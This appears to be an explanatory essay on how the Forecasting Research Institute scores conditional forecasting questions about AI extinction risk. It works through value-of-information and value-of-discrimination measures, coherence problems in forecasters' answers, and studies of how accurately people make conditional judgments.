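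Since exactly one of the 16 scenarios must happen, their probabilities had to add up to 100%. Each forecaster worked in a spreadsheet that showed their earlier answers and the P(U) implied by their new ones. The implied P(U) is the average of the 16 extinction estimates, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Forecasters could then revise their answers to the separate questions.

The skeptical superforecasters' implied P(U) was 0.94%. If none of the four events happened, it would fall to 0.3 times that figure, or roughly 0.3%. If all four happened, it would rise to 10.7 times, or about 10%. Even then, their average estimate would be lower than the 17% the concerned experts already gave. In a simplified tree with only CQ30 and CX50, the superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both would happen. Their estimate would rise to 6.21% if both happened and roughly halve if neither did.

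### Why the starting estimate moved

The 0.94% is nearly four times the average of 0.25% that the superforecasters gave in July 2023. Two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and the other five kept theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the cause was either the events of the intervening months or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. Forecasters should update on new events, but if the exercise caused the change, the scores that the researchers calculated from the July estimates were based partly on numbers that the two hadn't fully thought through.

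Both people's estimates roughly quadrupled several years before any of the four questions was due to resolve. The group had said a yes on ZA50 would multiply their estimates by 2.4 on average. The quadrupling, which nobody had asked about, was larger than most of the changes the survey set out to measure.

The two changes explain only part of the increase, because they add 3.5 percentage points across seven people, which would bring the average to about 0.8% at most. The rest probably arises because the researchers averaged the scenarios' probabilities and the extinction estimates separately and then multiplied the averages. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event is 1% likely and would put extinction at 10% if it happened, while another thinks it is 39% likely and would put extinction at 0.1%. The risk of extinction through this event is 0.1% for the first forecaster and about 0.04% for the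 second. But their average answers are 20% and 5.05%, which multiply to about 1%, ten times the first forecaster's figure.

In the July survey, too, the superforecasters' average answers on CX30 would fail the coherence check if one person held them, although each forecaster's own answers had to pass it. The average probability was 16% and the average relative risk was 13.4. Dividing both sides of the coherence condition by P(U) shows that P(c) multiplied by the relative risk can't exceed 1, but the product of these averages is 2.1.

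### Learning of an event and causing it

P(U|c) is the risk a forecaster would estimate after learning that c happened, which may differ from the risk if somebody made c happen. If a storm delays both Ana's train and her flight, she has less reason to worry about missing the flight. If the train is late because a passenger pulled the emergency brake, her flight will probably leave on time without her. Conditional probabilities based on news are called evidential, and those based on intervention are called causal.

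The trees are evidential, since interviewees could choose events that wouldn't themselves cause extinction. Metaculus (2023) likewise advises writers of conditional questions that two events may make a good pair because one leads to the other or because a third factor drives both.

A yes on ZA50, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, would on average multiply the experts' estimates by 1.4 and the superforecasters' by 2.4. That doesn't mean the developers could make the world safer by leaving the AI running, so nobody should read a tree as a list of things to prevent.

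With warning events, the evidential and causal effects can point in opposite directions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is, extinction has a probability of 10% when no warning comes, and if it isn't, 0.5%. A warning has a 50% chance of occurring if AI is hard to control and a 5% chance if it isn't, so its overall probability is 14%. After a warning, the chance that AI is hard to control rises from 20% to about 71%. What then happens to P(U) depends on how well people respond:

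| Reduction in risk from the response | P(U) today | P(U) after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

In the middle row, a warning halves the danger whether or not AI is hard to control, so a harmless warning would be worth arranging. News of a real warning still nearly doubles the estimate, because people learn that the danger was greater than they had thought. In the bottom row, the response is so effective that news of a warning lowers the estimate. CX50 rules out that case by requiring a weak response. This may partly explain why the superforecasters said that a yes would multiply their estimates by 23 on average, although one strong opinion contributed a lot to that figure.

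Forecasts can also affect the events they are about. If governments act on a prediction of disaster and prevent the disaster, the prediction turns out wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that sometimes no single forecast can be correct once people have reacted to it. One solution is to forecast each scenario separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it predicts temperatures under different levels of air pollution. But people can observe the result only for the scenario that occurs.

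Metaculus has the same difficulty scoring conditional questions. In one of its examples, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the search market, and 44% if it didn't. Once Bing's share is known, Metaculus scores one of these forecasts and ignores the other, so it never directly tests the 12-point difference that makes Bing's share a crux.

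### Are conditional forecasts any good?

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Most experiments have involved much simpler questions, and the results aren't encouraging.

By definition, P(A|B) is the probability that A and B both happen divided by the probability of B. In *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) briefly showed people scenes made up of shapes and asked them to estimate P(A|B), P(A and B) and P(B). People's direct estimates of P(A|B) didn't match the ratio of the other two well. People are unlikely to do better with extinction, so it isn't surprising that FRI's forecasters had trouble with coherence.

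A forecaster must also imagine how convincing an event would be if it happened. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested this by comparing students who learned a fact with students who only supposed it. Two of their experiments used decks of 20 cards, each showing an animal and a coloured square. The students saw the whole deck quickly, then drew a card face down. Some learned one half of it, for example that the square was green, and estimated the chance that the animal was a dog. Others made the same estimate while only supposing that the square was green. Their estimates were off by an average of 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 21 in the second, compared with 9 and 13 for the students who learned the colour.

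The third experiment was closer to forecasting. Students estimated how likely Bill Clinton was to have won or lost a swing state in the 1992 election, given his result in another. Those who saw the other result on a website gave an average probability of 64% that the second state had gone the same way. Those who merely supposed it gave 53%, close to the 51% from students who had no other result to go on. The students who supposed the result had an average error score of 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, while those who saw it scored 0.18. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people can't fully imagine what it would be like to believe a fact they are only supposing.

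Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, found a similar effect with bags of coloured balls. Participants judged which of two bags a ball had come from, either after seeing its colour or in advance. Compared with those who had seen the ball, participants who answered in advance for both colours had errors about a third larger, and those who imagined only one colour had errors more than 50% larger. They tended to change their beliefs too little. Considering both colours together removed the disadvantage only when the two bags were mirror images of each other. This is some reason to ask for P(U|not c) alongside P(U|c), although a rare disaster and its absence are far from mirror images.

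If people also react too little to imagined events about AI, FRI's scores are too low, and real events will change minds more than the forecasters predicted. But the students and online participants mostly worked with probabilities near the middle of the scale, while the superforecasters started at about one in 400. At such low probabilities, a careless answer can easily be too high. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% but types 1% because it seems like a small number overstates their estimate by a factor of ten.

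There is less evidence from real forecasts. Between August and November 2020, forecasters predicted five American indicators, including GDP and total COVID deaths, both for a Trump victory and for a Trump defeat. According to *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, only two of the five did better than chance when the 2022 figures came in. Five forecasts made during a pandemic are weak evidence, and they might have been just as bad without the condition. Nobody can score the forecasts for a Trump victory, because he lost. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, which planned about 60 conditional questions over 14 months from October 2023, could provide a larger test, but only of short-term forecasts.

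The tournament's 38 resolved questions don't help, because those forecasts had no conditions attached and covered at most about three years.

Forecasts can be tested for coherence before their outcomes are known, because if probabilities contradict one another, at least one is wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests language models this way by asking them about stock returns several years ahead (a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens). FRI's survey software applied the same principle to forecasts for 2100.

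Accuracy over decades is much harder to establish. Most studies of human forecasters use questions that resolve within two years, and McCaslin and colleagues note that the average question in one of the best-known competitions was open for 214 days. They also cite a study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which experts did better than simple extrapolation on some political questions over 25 years, though much worse than they had over two years. Forecasting extinction conditional on CX50 is far more demanding, because a forecaster in 2023 had to imagine a world up to 27 years away in which AI had killed a million people, and then judge what would happen in the 50 years after that.

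## Score how much a question tells one forecaster

After a forecaster gives P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), the researchers derive P(U|not c) and score the crux question. The score, FRI's value of information (VOI), combines how far each answer would move the forecaster's estimate of U with how likely the forecaster thinks that answer is.

To measure the size of a move, McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), a standard statistical measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence of a new estimate from an old one is:

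KL(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

KL is in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. KL is zero if the estimate stays the same, and it depends heavily on the ratio between the new and old estimates. A rise from 0.1% to 10% gives 0.53 bits, while a rise from 40% to 50%, almost the same number of percentage points, gives 0.03.

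VOI is the average of the two possible divergences, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities for the two answers:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

### One answer worked through

The superforecaster who put CX30 at the top of the group's 2030 ranking gave it a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The score follows in four steps:

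1. The estimate after a no is (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. The divergence after a yes is 0.1 × log(100) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.999), which is 0.664 − 0.136, or about 0.529 bits.
3. The divergence after a no, when the estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, is about 0.0002 bits.
4. The weighted average is 0.005 × 0.529 + 0.995 × 0.0002, or about 0.0029 bits.

More than nine tenths of the score comes from the yes, even though the forecaster considers a yes very unlikely.

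On its own, 0.0029 bits means little, so McCaslin and colleagues compare it with the most this person could possibly learn, which is the answer to U itself. There is a 0.1% chance that the answer is yes, which would be worth log(1,000), or 9.97 bits, and a 99.9% chance that it is no, which would be worth 0.0014 bits. The weighted average is 0.0114 bits. Dividing the score by this maximum gives the percentage of maximum VOI, or POM VOI:

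POM VOI = VOI / maximum VOI = 0.0029 / 0.0114 ≈ 25%

McCaslin and colleagues report the same figure for this respondent, so the formulas above reproduce their calculation.

### The same score as a fall in uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is entropy, which for a probability p is:

H(p) = −p × log(p) − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

Entropy is one bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The maximum VOI in the last calculation, 0.0114 bits, is the entropy of a 0.1% estimate. VOI is always equal to the amount by which the forecaster expects entropy to fall when the answer arrives:

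VOI = H(P(U)) − P(c) × H(P(U|c)) − P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))

To see why, expand the logarithms in the definition of KL:

KL(new, old) = −H(new) − new × log(old) − (1 − new) × log(1 − old)

Averaging over the two answers turns the last two terms into H(old), because a coherent forecaster's new estimates average out to the old one. The result is the old entropy minus the average new entropy, so FRI can describe POM VOI as the share of the uncertainty about U that a question is expected to resolve.

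KL divergence and the reduction in entropy are equal only on average. A yes on CX30 would move this forecaster from 0.1% to 10%, which would raise their entropy from 0.011 to 0.469 bits because they would be much less sure what will happen. Entropy still falls on average, since a no is 199 times as likely and reduces it a little. A footnote in McCaslin and colleagues' report mistakenly treats the two quantities as equal after a yes, although this doesn't affect the scores. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, prove that the two have the same average for any piece of evidence and note that a single piece of news can increase entropy. KL divergence is never negative, so it is the better measure of how much a single answer changed someone's mind.

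VOI is also the mutual information between c and U, which measures how far two events are from being independent. Imagine 100,000 futures that match the superforecaster's beliefs:

| | Futures, according to the forecaster | Futures, if CX30 and extinction were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| CX30 and extinction | 50 | 0.5 |
| Extinction without CX30 | 50 | 99.5 |
| CX30 without extinction | 450 | 499.5 |
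| Neither | 99,450 | 99,400.5 |

The score is again 0.0029 bits when calculated by multiplying each row's share of the 100,000 futures by the logarithm of its first number divided by its second, then adding the four results. If the columns were identical, every logarithm would be zero and this forecaster would learn nothing about extinction from the question. The table also shows that the score is symmetrical, meaning that learning about CX30 tells the forecaster as much about extinction, on average, as learning about extinction would tell them about CX30.

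VOI can also be read as the expected gain in a forecaster's score from learning the answer to a question. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so it is zero if they were certain of the right answer and negative otherwise. The superforecaster expects to score −0.0114 on extinction now and −0.0085 after learning the answer to CX30, and the difference is the VOI.

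### Why FRI divides by the maximum

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the problem with Adeeb, who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million. Adeeb must believe he has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever seeing evidence that raises his estimate to 0.1%, so even the most informative evidence he can imagine has a very low VOI. Comparing his raw scores with a worried expert's would mostly show that he is less worried.

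The same thing happens with actual answers. One concerned expert gave CX30 a 5% chance and said that it would triple their estimate. For someone at the experts' average of 17%, that would be a rise to 51%:

| | VOI | Maximum VOI | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster at 0.1%, rising to 10% | 0.0029 bits | 0.0114 bits | 25% |
| Expert at 17%, rising to 51% | 0.0234 bits | 0.658 bits | 3.6% |

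The expert would learn about eight times as many bits, but the superforecaster would resolve seven times as large a share of their uncertainty. POM VOI is better for finding what matters within one person's view. It doesn't measure whose uncertainty is larger, so a question can have a high percentage because it resolves most of a very small uncertainty.

These scores look worse than they are when read as ordinary percentages. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 17% and thinks a question is equally likely to resolve either way. If one answer would move the expert to about 21% and the other to about 13%, the question scores only about 1%. McCaslin and colleagues hadn't yet developed POM VOI when they collected the forecasts, so the respondents could not have been aiming for high scores on it.

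### What raises and lowers the score

Every row of this table is for a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1%:

| P(c) | P(U\|c) | P(U\|not c) | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.095% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.075% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 25% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0% | 68% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 0.095% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 0% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the superforecaster had said 5% instead of 10%, the score would have dropped from 25% to 10%. Few people can tell 5% from 10% when they imagine a world in which AI has locked millions of people out of their bank accounts, which is one reason scores can change so much when people answer again.

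The score also rises with P(c), because the forecaster becomes more likely to get the alarming answer and because a no becomes more reassuring when more of the total risk depends on a yes. Both effects stop at the ceiling, where P(c) × P(U|c) equals P(U) and a no removes the risk entirely. The rows with 0% in the third column are at the ceiling. The score reaches 100% only if c and U are certain to have the same answer, in which case asking c is the same as asking U.

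For a skeptic, the ceiling means that only improbable events can score high. An alarming event can score at most 29% if the forecaster in the table considers it 10% likely, and at most about 9% if they consider it 50% likely. The answer that scored 25% would have been incoherent if the superforecaster had given CX30 even the interviewers' minimum probability of 10%.

### When the forecaster's numbers disagree

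All of this assumes that the four probabilities fit together. For Hickman's forecaster, who started at 10% but whose other answers (P(c) of 40%, P(U|c) of 25% and P(U|not c) of 5%) imply 13%, the question has three possible scores:

- 0.144 bits, if the researchers collect only three numbers and derive a P(U|not c) of 0%.
- 0.068 bits, if they use all four numbers and keep 10% as the starting estimate.
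- 0.061 bits, if the forecaster first corrects their starting estimate to 13%.

FRI's software package for these calculations, *voivod*, has one function for respondents who gave three numbers and another for those who gave four. In this example, using one function instead of the other more than doubles the score.

The formula in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the middle figure, which exceeds the last one by KL(13%, 10%), or 0.007 bits. The difference is credit for the change of mind that came from considering the question. This is reasonable for someone using questions to work out what they think, but it does not apply to a forecaster who had already thought the matter through, or to anyone waiting for the answer. The code printed with the formula also uses base-10 logarithms but labels the result as bits, so its scores are about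 30% of the true number of bits. This doesn't change rankings, or POM VOI as long as the maximum is in the same units.

### Other ways to measure a useful question

Psychologists and statisticians have proposed several alternatives to VOI. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) compares the main ones, which differ in how they value an individual answer.

One score is the likelihood ratio, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1950 as the "weight of evidence". It compares how often c happens in futures where U happens with how often c happens in futures where U doesn't. Learning that c happened multiplies the odds of U (the chance that U happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by this ratio. Another score is absolute change, the average number of percentage points the estimate moves. VOI belongs to a third family, information gain, which Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956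 for valuing scientific experiments.

These measures can put the same questions in a different order. Suppose that the superforecaster at 0.1% also considers two invented questions. One is whether anyone will build AGI by 2070, which this person considers a coin toss and a precondition for extinction by AI. The other is whether an AI system will seize a nuclear arsenal, which they think has a chance of one in 100,000 but would raise their estimate to 50%:

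| Question | P(c) | P(U\|c) | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Average absolute change | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks people out (CX30) | 0.5% | 10% | 111 | 0.099 points | 25% |
| AGI by 2070 | 50% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.100 points | 8.8% |
| AI seizes a nuclear arsenal | 0.001% | 50% | 999 | 0.001 points | 0.3% |

By likelihood ratio the arsenal comes first, by absolute change AGI does (just), and by VOI it is CX30.

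The arsenal question ranks first on likelihood ratio because the ratio for a yes doesn't depend on how likely a yes is. Dai and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring VOI. Good's full measure, which Nelson calls Bayesian diagnosticity, averages over both answers, but it has a worse problem, which is that it becomes infinite if either answer would rule U in or out. Ana's question about whether her train will be two hours late would get an infinite score because a yes would make her certain to miss her flight, even though 99 times out of 100 the answer would barely change her probability of missing it.

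Absolute change treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% like a rise from 50% to 50.1%. It also gives different totals for the same information depending on whether the forecaster learns it all at once or in steps. In Ana's tree, learning about the train moves her estimate by 11.2 points on average, and then learning about the security queue moves it by another 4, for a total of 15.2. Learning about both at once moves it by only 11.2 points on average, because some of the second move reverses the first. VOI gives a total of 0.131 bits either way, with 0.106 from the train and 0.025 from the queue when she learns about them in turn.

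Frankel and Kamenica show that a measure corresponds to the benefit of information in some decision only if news that changes nothing scores zero, news never scores below zero, and the expected total doesn't depend on the order in which the news arrives. Absolute change fails the condition on order. VOI meets all three conditions, but so do many other measures, including squared change. With squared change, CX30 would resolve 4.9% of the superforecaster's uncertainty instead of 25%, and the arsenal question would rank above the AGI question. The 25% figure is therefore correct only when uncertainty is measured as entropy.

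Nelson also considers probability gain, the increase in the chance that someone's best guess will be right. All three questions in the table score zero on this measure, because "no extinction" remains at least as good a guess as "extinction" whatever the answer.

For a long time, psychologists could ignore the choice between measures because their questions were too easy to tell apart. In an experiment by Slowiaczek and colleagues, 196 of 199 people trying to identify a creature from an imaginary planet chose the question with the higher diagnosticity. Nelson recalculated the scores and found that every measure ranked those questions the same way, so the result supported them all equally. He then used a computer to search for cases where the measures disagreed strongly and gave some of these to new participants, whose choices contradicted diagnosticity. That is evidence against diagnosticity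 as a description of how people choose questions, but it doesn't show which measure is best for probabilities near 0.1%.

### Information that changes a decision

Outside forecasting, "value of information" usually means the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before they act. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, defined it this way in 1966. Under this definition, information is worth nothing if the decision-maker would do the same thing whatever they learned.

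Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. In dollars, the company's costs could be anything up to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything up to $2 million. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, with an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing its own costs would raise the expected profit by only about $10,000. Knowing the rival bid would raise it by about $281,000, or 27 times as much. Either fact would remove uncertainty about something important, but the company needs the rival bid to know how much it can charge and still win.

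Ana's train shows how the two kinds of value come apart. Suppose that missing the flight would cost her $500 and that a taxi would remove the risk, and that she can find out whether the train is late before she chooses:

| Extra cost of the taxi | Her choice without the news | What the news changes | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | Taxi | Nothing | $0 |
| $40 | Taxi | She takes the train if it is on time | $12 |
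| $80 | Train | She takes the taxi if the train is late | $24 |
| $250 | Train | Nothing | $0 |

The VOI is 0.106 bits in every row because her beliefs about the train and the flight don't change between rows. The dollar value depends on whether news about the train could move her estimate across the threshold at which a taxi becomes worthwhile. With an $80 taxi, that threshold is 16%, between her current 12% and the 40% she would reach if the train were late.

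Information can also change a decision without changing the estimate of U. Suppose Ana had planned to take the $40 taxi, then learned that her ticket allowed a free switch to a later flight. Her chance of missing the original flight if she took the train would still be 12%, but she would no longer have a reason to pay for the taxi. Whether her ticket allows a free switch therefore has a VOI of zero as a question about whether she misses her original flight. Likewise, a government deciding whether to sign a treaty on AI might most want to know whether inspectors could detect violations, even if the answer barely changed its estimate of extinction risk.

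The value of the three questions in the earlier table also depends on the decision. Suppose an official shares the superforecaster's beliefs and will support some precaution if the risk of extinction is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.03%, the official already supports the precaution, and only the news that nobody has built AGI could change that. If it is 1%, a yes on either CX30 or the nuclear arsenal would lead the official to support it. If it is 20%, only a yes on the nuclear arsenal would. CX30 has by far the highest VOI of the three, but its answer wouldn't change this official's decision at the 0.03% or 20% threshold.

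Frankel and Kamenica connect the two approaches by showing that, for a yes-or-no U, every valid measure of information is a weighted sum of the information's value for threshold decisions like these, over all possible thresholds. Squared change gives all thresholds equal weight. VOI gives a threshold r a weight of 1 / (r × (1 − r)), so a threshold of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%. VOI therefore measures usefulness across all these decisions combined, with most of the weight on people who would act on a very small risk or who need near certainty. That mixture is arguably a good fit for extinction, since many people would pay for precautions well before the risk reached 50%, but it is a poor guide to any one official's choice.

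Because FRI's scores leave out particular decisions, forecasters don't have to agree on how bad extinction would be, what a precaution is worth or which policies are available. People with opposite politics can answer the same three questions. The scores can also be used before anyone knows what decisions the answers will inform. Nelson describes measures of this kind as suited to gathering information when no immediate action is required, as in pure research.

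McCaslin and colleagues go further and argue that if U matters a lot for policy, the nearer events must matter for policy in proportion to how likely they are and how closely they relate to U. The official's case shows why that doesn't follow. A crux can be closely related to U without changing which available choice is best, and an answer that arrives after the decision has no value for that decision, however informative it is.

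They do plan to consider decisions later. In their outline of a complete forecasting project, researchers first write informative questions and collect forecasts. They then ask experts and skilled forecasters which policies would reduce the risk most and what those policies would cost, and ask policymakers whether the results are useful before starting on new questions. They say many projects will skip some of these stages. Howard's calculation needs a list of options and the cost of each, so it can't begin until someone has completed the policy stage.

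## Score whether a question separates two camps

VOI applies to one forecaster at a time. Two people who disagree about extinction can both expect to learn a lot from a question and still end up as far apart as they started. FRI scores questions for disagreements using the value of discrimination (VOD).

### From two forecasts to one score

McCaslin and colleagues define VOD as two people's current disagreement about U, minus the disagreement they should expect after the crux question resolves. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues use the same definition in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, their account of the adversarial collaboration. They call a question with a positive score a convergent crux and one with a negative score a divergent crux.

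Both reports measure disagreement with the KL divergence, applied in both directions. If one forecaster's estimate is a and the other's is b, KL(a, b) is what the second person would gain in expected log score by switching to a, if a is right. Since nobody knows who is right, they add the gain in the other direction:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

VOD = D now − (w × D after a yes + (1 − w) × D after a no)

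Here w is the probability of a yes. Most of the terms in the two divergences cancel, which leaves a simpler formula for D:

D(a, b) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

Disagreement in this sense is the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between their odds.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example in which the crux is whether anyone will build AGI:

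| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| P(c): someone builds AGI | 99% | 1% |
| P(U) | 60% | 1% |
| P(U\|c) | 60% | 60% |
| P(U\|not c) | 60% | 0.4% |

Right now their disagreement is 0.59 × log(1.5 / 0.0101), or 1.28 with base-10 logarithms. If AGI arrives, both will be at 60% and their disagreement will be zero. If it doesn't, Bob will be slightly more confident than he is today and their disagreement will be about 1.53. With w at 50%, the expected disagreement is about 0.77, and the VOD is about 0.52.

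The 50% is a compromise between Alice's 99% and Bob's 1%. FRI multiplies the two people's odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back to a probability. Alice's odds are 99 and Bob's are 1/99, so the compromise is odds of 1, or 50%. For forecasts of 50% and 10%, it would be 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer this method to a geometric mean of the probabilities because it makes the chances of a yes and a no add up to 100%. For the same two forecasts, the geometric mean of the probabilities would be 22% for a yes and 67% for a no, which add up to 89%.

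Two people who barely disagree can't converge much, so FRI also divides VOD by their present disagreement to get a percentage of maximum VOD (POM VOD). Alice and Bob's question scores about 40%. A score of 100% would mean that they would agree completely whatever the answer was. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example close to that maximum, in which one person puts extinction at 1% and the other at 40%. The question is whether explosive economic growth will happen by 2030, and they put the chance at 1% and 44% respectively. Both would put extinction at 90% after such growth and below 1% without it. The question scores 99.3% because they disagree about extinction almost entirely as a result of disagreeing about growth.

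VOD is defined for two people, so to compare the camps in the adversarial collaboration, FRI paired every concerned participant with every skeptic, scored all 121 pairs, and reported the median. The median pair can differ from question to question.

### Points or logarithms

A simpler VOD would just subtract one percentage from the other. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Suppose one person is at 20% and another at 0.1%, and consider two ways in which they could come closer:

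| Change | Fall in the gap in points | Fall in FRI's measure |
|---|---|---|
| The person at 0.1% moves to 1% | 4.5% | 44% |
| The person at 20% moves to 19% | 5% | 6% |

Measured in points, the two changes are about equally good. In FRI's measure, the skeptic's tenfold increase closes almost half of the disagreement. I think FRI's measure is closer to what most people mean by a skeptic changing their mind, but someone who cares about the average of the two estimates, perhaps because they have to set a budget, would find the points more useful.

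The percentages aren't interchangeable, though Rosenberg and colleagues treat them as if they were. For the typical pair on their best question, they apply a POM VOD of 5.35% to a gap of 22.7 points and report an expected gap of 21.48. Weighting the two possible gaps by the probability of each answer gives an expected gap of about 21.7, a reduction of about 1 point rather than 1.2. The difference is small here but can be large for other questions.

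### The camps have to disagree about the nearer event

Working in points makes it easier to see where convergence comes from. The derivation below is not FRI's, but it needs only the law of total probability.

Call the camp with the higher estimate A and the other B, and assume that A's estimate is still the higher one after either answer. Define a camp's swing, S, as the difference between its two possible estimates:

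S = P(U|c) − P(U|not c)

1. A's estimate today is P_A(U|not c) + P_A(c) × S_A.
2. If the probability of a yes is really w, A's average estimate after the answer will be P_A(U|not c) + w × S_A.
3. Subtracting, A's estimate will fall on average by (P_A(c) − w) × S_A.
4. By the same steps, B's estimate will rise on average by (w − P_B(c)) × S_B.
5. The gap is A's estimate minus B's, so it shrinks by the sum of the two.

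Expected reduction = (P_A(c) − w) × S_A + (w − P_B(c)) × S_B

If both camps give the event the same probability, any compromise between them is that same probability, so both brackets and the expected reduction are zero, however large the swings are. A coherent forecaster doesn't expect their estimate to move on average, so when both camps agree on how likely each answer is, neither expects the gap between them to change on average. If the gap shrinks after one answer, it must grow after the other.

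If the camps can change places, the result is worse, because the expected gap grows. Suppose A is at 20% and B at 10%, and both think a yes is 50% likely. A yes would move A to 30% and B to 5%, while a no would move A to 10% and B to 15%. A yes would therefore widen the gap from 10 points to 25, and a no would put B 5 points above A, so the average gap would be 15 points.

FRI's logarithmic measure is stricter still. KL divergence is jointly convex, so when two people give the same P(c), their expected disagreement after learning the answer can't be smaller than their disagreement now. If they disagree about U and the answer would move either of them, their expected disagreement must be larger, which makes VOD negative. One question in the adversarial collaboration, on whether there would be a theoretical solution to AI alignment by 2030, roughly fits this case. The median forecast in both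 camps was 5%, a yes would have cut the concerned camp's median forecast of U from 25% to 2%, and the median POM VOD was −1.95%.

If the two swings are the same size, w cancels out and the gap shrinks by the swing times the difference in P(c). This is almost the case for the pair who disagreed about economic growth. Their swings are both about 90 points and their forecasts of growth are 43 points apart, so the question should close about 38.5 of the 39 points between them. Rosenberg and colleagues had this sort of explanation in mind when they looked for short-term cruxes. If the camps disagreed about how soon AI would write code to improve itself, but agreed that this would be very dangerous, their disagreement about extinction should mostly disappear once they knew whether it had happened.

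The effect on the gap also depends on whether the event is alarming or reassuring. Suppose A thinks a reassuring event is 50% likely and B thinks it is 10% likely. The event would lower A's estimate from 20% to 10%, and its absence would raise A's estimate to 30%, so A's swing is −20 points. With w at 25%, the gap should grow by 5 points, ignoring any change in B's estimate, because A's current estimate assumes the good news is more likely than w. A good convergent crux is therefore an alarming event that the worried camp considers more likely than the skeptics do, or a reassuring event that the worried camp considers less likely.

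Some definitions of a crux require the two sides to disagree about it. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a language model for factual questions where disagreement between forecasters would lead them to different estimates. Another of its prompts has the model imagine the forecasts its clones would make and find the main axes of disagreement among them. A question to which everyone gave the same probability wouldn't qualify, but it could still have a very high VOI if the answer would greatly change their minds.

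### Two questions for the same camps

Suppose A puts the chance of extinction at 20% and B puts it at 0.1%, and they consider two invented questions. The treaty question is whether talks on an international AI treaty will collapse by 2030. The company question is whether AI agents will be running a large company without human managers by then.

| | Treaty question, A | Treaty question, B | Company question, A | Company question, B |
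|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(c) | 30% | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| P(U\|c) | 40% | 0.3% | 30% | 0.5% |
| P(U\|not c) | 11.4% | 0.014% | 10% | 0.056% |
| POM VOI | 9.9% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

Based on POM VOI, both camps should prefer the treaty question. If the talks collapsed, A's estimate would double and B's would triple. Learning the answer to the question would resolve about a tenth of each camp's uncertainty.

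The gap between the camps is 19.9 points. If the talks collapse it will be 39.7 points, and if they don't it will be 11.4. Both camps give a collapse a 30% chance, so the expected gap is:

0.30 × 39.7 + 0.70 × 11.4 = 19.9 points

The company question would leave a gap of 29.5 points after a yes and 9.9 after a no. The camps disagree about how likely a yes is, so the result depends on w. Taking the simple average of their forecasts, 30%, gives:

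0.30 × 29.5 + 0.70 × 9.9 = 15.8 points

The expected gap falls by about 4.1 points. A's share of this is (0.50 − 0.30) × 20, or 4 points, and B's is (0.30 − 0.10) × 0.44, or 0.09. B's estimate would rise fivefold after a yes, but it would hardly move in points. Nearly all of the convergence comes from A becoming less worried if the AI-run company, to which it gave a 50% chance, doesn't appear.

The ranking by VOI is therefore the reverse of the ranking by VOD. With FRI's logarithmic measure and its own compromise for w, POM VOD is −8% for the treaty question and 34% for the company question. A researcher who selected questions by averaging both camps' POM VOI would choose the treaty question, which should leave the camps slightly further apart.

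Both camps still have good reason to want the answer to the treaty question, and a government worried about extinction might want it more than either camp does. But we shouldn't expect the answer to bring the camps together. VOI doesn't show this because it uses each camp's P(c) separately and never compares the two values.

### Each camp expects the other to move

The choice of w is less innocent than it looks. For the company question:

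| Whose forecast supplies w | w | Expected fall in the gap | POM VOD (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 50% | 0.2 points | 16% |
| Simple average | 30% | 4.1 points | 31% |
| FRI's compromise | 25% | 5.1 points | 34% |
| Camp B | 10% | 8.0 points | 45% |

Each camp expects the question to change mostly the other's estimate. A expects its own estimate to stay the same on average, so from A's point of view the gap can shrink only if B becomes more worried, and B's estimate can't rise by many points. B expects A's estimate to fall by 8 points.

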